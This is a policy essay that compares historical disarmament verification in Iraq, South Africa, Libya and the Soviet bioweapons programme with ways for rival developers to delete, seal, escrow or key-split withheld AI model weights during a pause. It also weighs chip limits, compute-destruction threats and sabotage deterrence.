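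After destroying its weapons, Iraq could still have made more. The *Comprehensive Report* estimates that by 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. A former Iraqi expert thought that nerve agents would take up to two years, if Iraq could import the ingredients. For a deleted AI model, the comparable figure is the time its developer would need to retrain it.

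### How inspectors checked South Africa's declaration

South Africa also destroyed its weapons before outsiders could watch, but other countries came to believe that it had done so. It had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, and had dismantled them by 1991. That year it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme on 24 March 1993, according to South African History Online. By then South Africa had also destroyed most of the programme's records.

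The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, had to establish whether South Africa's declarations were correct, meaning that everything in them was accurate, and complete, meaning that they left nothing out. The agency's member states had specifically asked it to verify completeness, according to the IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992). Completeness is harder to check because inspectors can't count material they haven't been shown.

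Uranium gave the inspectors an indirect way to check. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant concentrates it and leaves behind a much larger amount of depleted uranium. If the depleted uranium still contains 0.3% uranium-235, then each kilogram enriched to 90% requires

(90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 218 kg

of natural uranium and leaves 217 kg of waste. Making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly a bomb's worth, would leave about 5.4 tonnes. A state that hid the bomb material would also have to explain the waste, the missing natural uranium and the plant's operating history. These figures are illustrative, but they show why inspectors can learn something about uranium they have never seen.

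South African officials gave the agency thousands of pages of documents and invited its inspectors to visit any site connected with the weapons programme. They refused to discuss foreign suppliers or the systems that might have carried the weapons. Kelley, who investigated the weapons, reports that that investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, while reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds. In August 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its weapons.

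The rest of the accounting took much longer. Work on whether South Africa had declared all its low-enriched uranium continued after the IAEA's 1993 report (Heinonen, 2014, *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*). Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's representative at the IAEA, pointed out that the agency took nearly 18 years to conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use (*Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*).

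Other countries trusted South Africa long before that, so their trust can't have depended on the accounts balancing. South Africa had invited inspectors to places it had no legal duty to open. Its costly war in Angola had ended, its political system was changing, and it had much to gain from ending its isolation, so it had little reason to keep a secret bomb. B would likewise more readily believe that A had deleted the model if it could see that A no longer had much use for it, although the deletion would then be less of a sacrifice.

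Because of this trust, South Africa could even keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium, under inspection. Such uranium is the hardest part of a simple bomb to obtain, so South Africa gave up its weapons but kept some of what it would need to rebuild them.

Kelley concludes that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. His team had to rely on circumstantial evidence because the weapons and most of the records were gone. If A also destroyed its training records to make its deletion more binding, inspectors would find it harder to trace where the weights had been.

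### America's renunciation and the Soviet programme

The United States destroyed its biological weapons without persuading the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use such weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. The US Army destroyed most of the stocks over the next few years.

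The United States gave up little by this decision, because it kept its nuclear weapons. A six-month government review had found that biological weapons offered no compelling military advantage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* considers it plausible that Nixon also wanted to persuade poorer countries that these weapons were not worth having, although secret American trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. Criticism of the US use of herbicides in Vietnam was probably another reason for the decision. A Soviet official could therefore explain the announcement without concluding that the United States wanted to cooperate.

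In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that the American programme really had ended.

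Earlier inspections might not have changed Soviet policy. Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the United States did, and a genuine American renunciation increased the advantage the weapons could give them. But without inspections, Soviet officials could tell their scientists that they were only keeping up with the United States.

The Soviet programme also shows how long a large secret can last in a closed country. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got a detailed account from inside the programme only when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Historians estimate that the programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each of 30,000 employees had independently had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would have been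 95%. But many probably didn't know what their work was for, and those who did faced severe punishment for talking. An estimate based only on the number of people involved may therefore greatly overstate the chance that a secret will come out.

The United States also had a tiny hidden stock. After Nixon extended his order to toxins in 1970, officials at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, which a Senate inquiry made public in 1975. The officials had disobeyed the president, so even an honest government could have been wrong when it said that everything was gone. An AI company's chief executive could make the same mistake if an engineer who disagreed with a deletion had kept a copy.

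The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war with the United States, so the Americans never learned how much giving up their own might have hurt them. American nuclear weapons would have given Soviet leaders a strong reason not to use biological ones. Similarly, deletion would be safest for a developer that could still, without the deleted model, deter a rival from breaking the pause or withstand it if one did.

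### Libya and the fear of disarming

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had bought parts for thousands of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. It had also received drawings for a nuclear bomb. Kelley attributes the decision partly to the invasion of Iraq, which made Libya fear that it could be next, and partly to its wish to end sanctions and sell oil again.

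Libya let outsiders remove the most important parts of its nuclear weapons program. The United States took the centrifuge equipment, and the bomb drawings went to secure storage in the United States and Britain. Two weapons specialists from the IAEA spent about 30 person-days in the country and visited around 20 facilities. Libya soon got what it wanted, as governments lifted sanctions and oil sales resumed. Kelley writes that it then saw little reason to stay open to inspectors.

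Libya declared only part of its chemical weapons under Muammar Gaddafi. After his government fell in 2011, the new authorities reported an undeclared stock of mustard gas, including filled artillery shells. The stock does not appear to have been large, but inspectors had worked in Libya for years without finding it.

Gaddafi's fall has made other governments warier of disarming. When he used force against an uprising in 2011, the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. A NATO-led air campaign helped the rebels overthrow him, and they killed him that October. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to invade. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi that month for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. In 2017 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said the unfortunate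 lesson from Libya was to get nuclear weapons and never give them up.

It is doubtful that keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. Kelley argues that Libya had no real nuclear weapons programme, only some documents it had no way to exploit. If Libya had carried on, it might still not have had a bomb by 2011. It would also have stayed under sanctions and might have been attacked sooner. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so it did not need Libya's example to want them.

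But foreign governments may have been less willing to bomb a country that might have a nuclear weapon. Leaders deciding whether to disarm will also remember that the West welcomed Gaddafi back after he disarmed, and that he was dead within eight years. His bargain gave him relief from sanctions, but no lasting guarantee of his safety. A Chinese official considering whether to delete a withheld model could similarly fear that the United States would accept the concession and later exploit the weakness it created, perhaps in a dispute unrelated to AI.

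### Why weights are harder to account for than weapons

Much of the evidence in these cases came from physical traces. Five years after Iraq destroyed its biological weapons, inspectors found anthrax DNA on fragments of them. Enriching uranium leaves tonnes of waste. Copying a model's weights leaves no comparable physical trace, only computer logs that the developer may control.

The closest biological equivalent to model weights is seed stock, the small samples of bacteria from which a laboratory grows more. Iraq had imported 103 vials and handed over 90 unopened, but it had used the other 13. UNMOVIC concluded that accounting for everything grown from the opened vials would be "virtually impossible", because Iraq could have spread new samples across the country. Inspectors had to watch for signs that someone was using the samples. Similarly, detecting the use of a covert copy of a model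 would require monitoring the chips that could run it.

Weapon designs are even more like model weights. When inspectors took Libya's bomb drawings, they couldn't tell whether anyone had copied them, a question Kelley calls "impossible to answer". Switzerland had a similar problem with files, including plans for nuclear weapons, that it had seized from suspected members of Khan's network. The Swiss government wanted the files gone and announced in 2008 that it had destroyed them, but the next year it disclosed that copies it had lost track of had turned up in the federal prosecutor's archives.

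Inspectors can also create copies. In early 2003 they copied the hard drives of trading companies in Baghdad and left a second set with the Iraqi authorities under IAEA seals, so that Iraq could detect any tampering. According to Kelley, the FBI found the sealed drives after the invasion and never returned them. Inspectors checking a deletion should therefore record a hash of the weights instead of taking a copy as evidence.

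In other ways, a hidden model is less of a worry than a hidden weapon. Some of Iraq's mustard gas could remain dangerous for well over a decade, whereas a model that old would be useless for breaking out of a pause. Whoever kept a covert copy would also need a great many chips to get much benefit from it, but a soldier can fire a hidden shell from an ordinary gun.

Know-how may last longer in AI than in weapons programmes. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on skills that people learn from each other and can't fully write down. If nobody practised those skills for long enough, nuclear weapons could become harder to build. A developer in a pause would keep training and running permitted models, so its staff would stay in practice while chips and methods improved. Deletion would therefore probably become easier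 to reverse over time, unlike real disarmament, which may become harder.

Even for nuclear weapons, experts have not settled how much evidence is enough. A 2021 disarmament meeting run by VERTIC, a verification research group, included a paper on that question. The meeting also covered how inspectors had tried to ensure that South Africa's disarmament was irreversible (VERTIC, 2021).

The four cases are also a biased sample, because a state that hid its weapons successfully would not appear among them. Historians know about the CIA's poison from a senator, Libya's shells from a new government and the Soviet programme from a defector. Other hidden stocks may still be secret, so B can't use these cases to estimate how often a declared deletion would be genuine.

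A pause would also give inspectors much less time. The IAEA needed 17 months from de Klerk's announcement to confirm that South Africa had dismantled its weapons, even with the government's help. In the running example, after about ten and a half months, faster retraining could leave B too little time to respond. At the South African pace, inspectors would finish after the deletion had lost most of its value.

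## Would locking the model away commit a developer as well as deletion?

A developer could avoid some of the losses from deletion by keeping the weights and giving up only the ability to use them without others' agreement. This arrangement can commit the developer about as well as deletion does, if nobody can unlock the weights quickly and no copy exists elsewhere. Limits on chips, by contrast, slow down a developer regardless of what models it has, including hidden ones.

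The table compares six arrangements in the running example, where A's withheld model is six months beyond the frozen level and would take three months to retrain. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a model's weights, so the entries are estimates.

| Arrangement | Delay to a breakout by A | If B cheats | Exposure to theft | If A has a covert copy | What B can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
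| Deletion | 3 months at first, then less | A has to retrain | None for the model, though A's methods remain | No delay | Inspectors erasing the known copies |
| Sealing by A | Days | A reopens the store in days | Lower than for a model in use | No delay | Whether the seal is intact |
| Custody by a third party | The notice period, up to the retraining time | A gets the model back after the notice period, if the custodian agrees | Depends on the custodian's security | No delay | The custodian's reports |
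| Key split between A and B | The retraining time | A has to retrain, because B will refuse to help | A thief needs both the file and the key | No delay | Its own share of the key |
| Limits on chips | All of A's research slows | A has its model but fewer chips to run it on | Unchanged | The delay remains | Declared chips, but not hidden ones |
| Destroying chips and chip factories | Possibly years | Both sides recover slowly | Unchanged, though a thief has fewer chips too | The delay remains | The demolition |

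### Sealing and custody

Sealing is the weakest way to lock the model away. A would move the weights to an offline store in its own building, and inspectors would fit seals, cameras and an alarm. A could still break in and be running the model within days, but the alarm would alert B immediately. If a 12-month lead is decisive, A would still need six months of research after opening the store, and a reliable alarm would give B all six months to respond. If a six-month lead is decisive, B would have only the few days A needs to load the model. Sealing is therefore better than deletion only when B can respond quickly and A's main worry is that it might need the model back.

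Under custody, A has to wait for the custodian to return the model or retrain it, so a breakout is delayed by the notice period or the retraining time, whichever is shorter. If the custodian releases the model after *r* months' notice, then by the same reasoning as for deletion, B has 6 + *r* months to respond to a breakout by A, and A has 12 − *r* months to respond to one by B. One month's notice gives B 7 months and A 11. Three months' notice gives them 9 months each, the same as deletion.

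So custody can commit A as firmly as deletion, and A would get the model back when the pause ended. Researchers could study it under supervision in the meantime. The parties could also choose the length of the notice period, which they can't do with the retraining time. But custody doesn't bind A for longer than deletion does, because A could retrain the model instead of waiting out the notice period. Once retraining takes two weeks, a three-month notice period delays A by only two weeks.

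Custody may even be the better signal. In the earlier example, a sincere developer lost 1 by deleting its model and a cheat lost 4, including 3 for the lost head start. If the prospect of getting the model back reduced the loss common to both from 1 to 0.3, the sincere developer would lose 0.3 under custody and the cheat 3.3. Each gains 2 from being believed, so only the sincere developer would agree. This depends on the lock being secure. A cheat that saw more than a 43% chance of getting the model out early, through theft, bribery or political pressure, would expect to lose less than 2 and would agree too.

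A custodian that both sides trust may be hard to find. China would have little reason to trust an American agency, and a neutral state would have to guard the weights against both countries' hackers. An offline store is easier to defend than a company's working network, but the AI Futures Project's Plan A would physically protect even models in use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the data centres' links to the outside would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for drives. Taking 20 years to copy a two-terabyte model implies a link of about 25 kilobits a second, slower than an old dial-up modem.

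The custodian would also have to judge whether B had cheated, and it might wrongly give A the model or wrongly refuse. Suppose a single custodian has a 10% chance of making each mistake. If three custodians voted and two had to agree, the chance of each mistake would fall to about 3%, provided they decided independently. It would fall by less if the custodians were three small states under pressure from the same great power, because their decisions would not be independent.

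The parties would need another rule for returning the model when the pause ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear under what conditions governments should relax such limits. If the parties couldn't agree on a rule, A might never get its model back, and it would then lose as much as if it had deleted the model.

A covert copy defeats sealing and custody just as it defeats deletion, because A could hand one set of weights to a custodian and start its breakout with another. All these arrangements therefore need the same inspections. Custody has two small advantages over deletion. A sincere developer has less reason to hide a copy as insurance if it can get the model back lawfully. Inspectors investigating suspicious activity could also rerun a recorded calculation with the weights in custody, and if they got the same result, they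 would know that A had used the withheld model. After a deletion, they could show only that A wasn't using the permitted model it had declared.

Custody is better than deletion when the parties trust a custodian, the model is useful for safety research, and A sees a substantial risk that B will cheat. Deletion is better when theft is the greater danger, or when A's government could force the custodian to give the model back.

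### Splitting the key with a rival

A and B could do without a custodian by encrypting the weights and splitting the key between them, so that neither share reveals anything without the other. A would store the encrypted file, but if B broke the pause, B would never help A open it. A would therefore lose as much as it would by deleting the weights if B cheats, but much less if B is honest.

The economist Oliver Williamson described the logic of such arrangements in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may hesitate to build a factory useful to only one customer, because the customer might cancel. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a "hostage", something valuable that it loses if it cancels. But the supplier might invent a grievance to keep the hostage. Williamson therefore recommended a hostage that matters to the giver but is worth little to the holder, and suggested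 that a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the plainer one.

By this standard, the weights would be a bad hostage to give B, because B could run the model. Half of a split key is a good hostage, because B can't use it alone but can destroy it to make the loss of the model permanent. Deletion isn't a hostage, because A gets nothing back by keeping the pause, whereas a split key gives A a continuing reason to keep it, at least until the model is out of date. This also fits Quek's finding that refundable costs can work even when they are small.

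Williamson also argued that two sides can exchange hostages, each giving the other power over something it values, so that both have a reason to keep the bargain. B has no withheld model, but it could leave a large deposit or place some of its chips in a third country. Exchanging hostages is better than deletion when both sides have something of similar value to offer and expect to keep dealing with each other. It is worse when the two governments quarrel often, because B might destroy its share over a trade dispute.

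### Limiting or destroying chips

Deletion lengthens B's response window but shortens A's, whereas chip limits can lengthen both. In Gan's model, a developer with a quarter of the chips does research at half the speed. If A kept its withheld model but gave up three-quarters of its chips, its remaining six months of research would take 12, giving B that long to respond. Deletion would give B nine months, or only six if A had a covert copy. If B made the same chip cut, it would need 36 months instead of 18 to get far enough ahead of A's model.

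Developers would also lose far more from these limits than from giving up one model, because they use the same chips to serve customers. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, therefore treats chips and models as partial substitutes. It proposes setting the level of a pause by how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar measure, aiming to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. For AI, the post proposes two to three years, so that the actual time would still be at least one year if the estimate were badly wrong.

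The parties could reach that target by destroying the strongest models, cutting chips or both. The author suggests that allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as safe as allowing Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The author's instinct is to destroy at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

However, destroying closed models sets developers back only to the best open-weight model, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind. The author also believes that AI could fully automate its own improvement in one to two years at the current pace. Together, these estimates give 18 to 32 months before full automation, so deletion alone might fall short of the target, and chip limits would have to provide the rest of the delay. If someone later leaked a more efficient training method, the author would want the pause's overseers to consider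 deleting the strongest permitted model as well.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed going further by having the United States, its allies and China destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories use, and disperse the engineers. The commenter expected it to take 10 to 20 years to rebuild all this and train leading models again. The machines would be relatively easy to find. *AI breakout time* reports that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced ones, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each.

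One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would have a larger advantage if the world had destroyed the rest. The commenter answered that most chips would wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project.

Hidden chips matter more when cuts are deeper. Suppose two countries have a million chips each and one hides 50,000. If both cut their declared stocks to 900,000, the cheating country has about 6% more chips than its rival. If they cut to 100,000, it has 50% more. Deep cuts therefore need a much more accurate count. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A projects inspectors would locate 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 15,000 out of a million unlocated.

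Plan A estimates that a secret project on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A covert copy of a withheld model might shorten that, so deletion is still of some use alongside chip limits. But if inspectors can count chips well and can't rule out a covert copy, chip limits are the safer choice. Deletion is better when the parties need to act within weeks, or when neither will accept the economic damage of chip limits.

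### Plan A's threat to destroy data centres

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's computing power. Both countries would keep building data centres while they limited AI research, so a later breakout would be much faster. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 but might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have so many more chips.

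The proposed safeguard, mutually assured compute destruction, applies to data centres built after the agreement. Kokotajlo describes two versions, which the United States and China could combine. In one, each country's new chips stop working unless they keep receiving codes from the other country. In the other, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before that happened. The aim is to destroy the chips without missiles landing near Washington or Beijing.

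In Williamson's terms, the data centres are exchanged hostages. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that they would work. A country would have to detect a violation within days, then act before the cheat could disable the codes or send troops to defend its sites. It would also have to be willing to act. Fear of retaliation, which deters a nuclear first strike, would here discourage the injured country from punishing the cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. Forethought adds that the factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, since the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly.

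Kokotajlo accepts that the costs would be huge and says they should be, so that no country destroys data centres over a tariff dispute. He concedes that governments might be "too chicken" to act if a breakout seemed likely to turn out well, but thinks that would still be better than an unregulated race.

The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they escalate to destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company works on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve but American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The post argues that governments sign agreements to get something better than this, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules, and would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without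 such a process.

One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. Even without one, the author wrote, the threat of destruction and openness about research would significantly improve on the status quo. The critic replied that a country might use the threat for other purposes. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips, China might gain by destroying everyone's. The critic added that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI breakout had begun.

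The reply explains why the world might be better off with Plan A, but not why China or the United States would sign it, so it doesn't answer the criticism. Locking the model away has a milder form of the same problem, because someone must decide whether B has cheated before A gets its model back. Deletion doesn't depend on anyone making the right decision in a crisis.

Plan A's threat suits a long pause better than deletion does, because growing stocks of chips would make it quick to retrain a deleted model. But the threat does little about a model that A already has. Forethought warns that a cheat could copy its weights out of the data centres before its rival destroyed them. The threat also doesn't cover older chips, so A could still run a withheld model on those if it had kept the weights.

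### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that relies on threats and needs no treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI, and that AI projects are easy to sabotage. A country seeking such superiority would therefore expect others to disable its project first.

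The sabotage could escalate from spying on the developer to secretly corrupting its training runs, then to openly attacking its data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, and finally to bombing them. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as an aspiration because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They write that even a treaty would be "toothless" without verification. They also consider mutual disarmament unstable, which suggests they would put little faith in two rivals deleting their models.

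But deletion could make sabotage a better deterrent, because A would have to begin a breakout with a training run that B could find and attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that proponents of the strategy underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. A breakout that began with a withheld model would be even harder to spot.

Sabotage is better than deletion when rivals won't cooperate at all, because B needs nobody's permission to threaten it. If they will cooperate, sabotage is a dangerous substitute for deletion, because a mistaken attack could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend inspections and shared off-switches to reduce that risk.

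### Deleting together, in steps or on conditions

If A and B both have withheld models, neither may want to delete first. They could destroy their models at an agreed time, with each side's inspectors in the other's data centre. Beforehand, both could encrypt their known copies and exchange shares of the keys, so that each side could make the other's copies unreadable by destroying the share it held. Neither side would have to go first, although either could still have a covert copy. Two equal rivals would also need to check that deletion helped them, because it can halve their response windows when what matters is a lead over the other side.

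The developers could also move gradually, but a single model is hard to give up in pieces. If A erased a random tenth of the weights, the model would probably work badly, but A could repair it with further training in far less time than it would take to start again. Chips are easier to give up gradually. A could first delete a weaker withheld model, then put its strongest one in custody and delete it only if B had declared its chips and admitted inspectors.

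The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy of this kind for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, makes it on schedule and invites the other side to reciprocate. It keeps making small concessions for a while even if the other side does nothing, but makes larger ones only if the other side reciprocates. Each concession should be easy to check, and none should leave the first side unable to defend itself.

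President John F. Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. President George H. W. Bush went further in September 1991, promising to destroy America's ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises eight days later. The two sides did not arrange any inspections, and American officials later said Russia had not kept all of its promises.

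Osgood's approach is better than immediate deletion when B is suspicious but might respond to goodwill. It is weaker against a patient cheat, which could match every small step and then betray A after the largest one, so A should not leave most of the risk until last. Scher and colleagues include a version of their proposed treaty that builds up to the full restrictions in stages, and a pause could schedule deletions in the same way.

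As a third option, A could promise to delete its model only if others act. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks opponents who treat every proposal for a mutual pause as a plan for America to stop alone. A conditional pledge would give them less to object to, because A would keep its model until B had acted. Several American developers could also make their pledges depend on one another.

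Such pledges can fail if they depend on too many parties. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 countries that together produced 55% of emissions, and it took effect in less than a year. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to delete, the chance that all five agreed would be 33%, but the chance that at least four did would be 74%. Requiring only four would be a poor choice if the one that refused had the strongest model.

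A conditional pledge is better than immediate deletion when A has good reason to fear deleting its model for nothing. But until B acts, someone could still steal the model, and A could still change its mind. A could make the pledge firmer by encrypting the weights and giving a neutral party a share of the key needed to open them, with instructions to destroy that share once B has met the conditions. A could then no longer back out, unless it had kept a secret copy.
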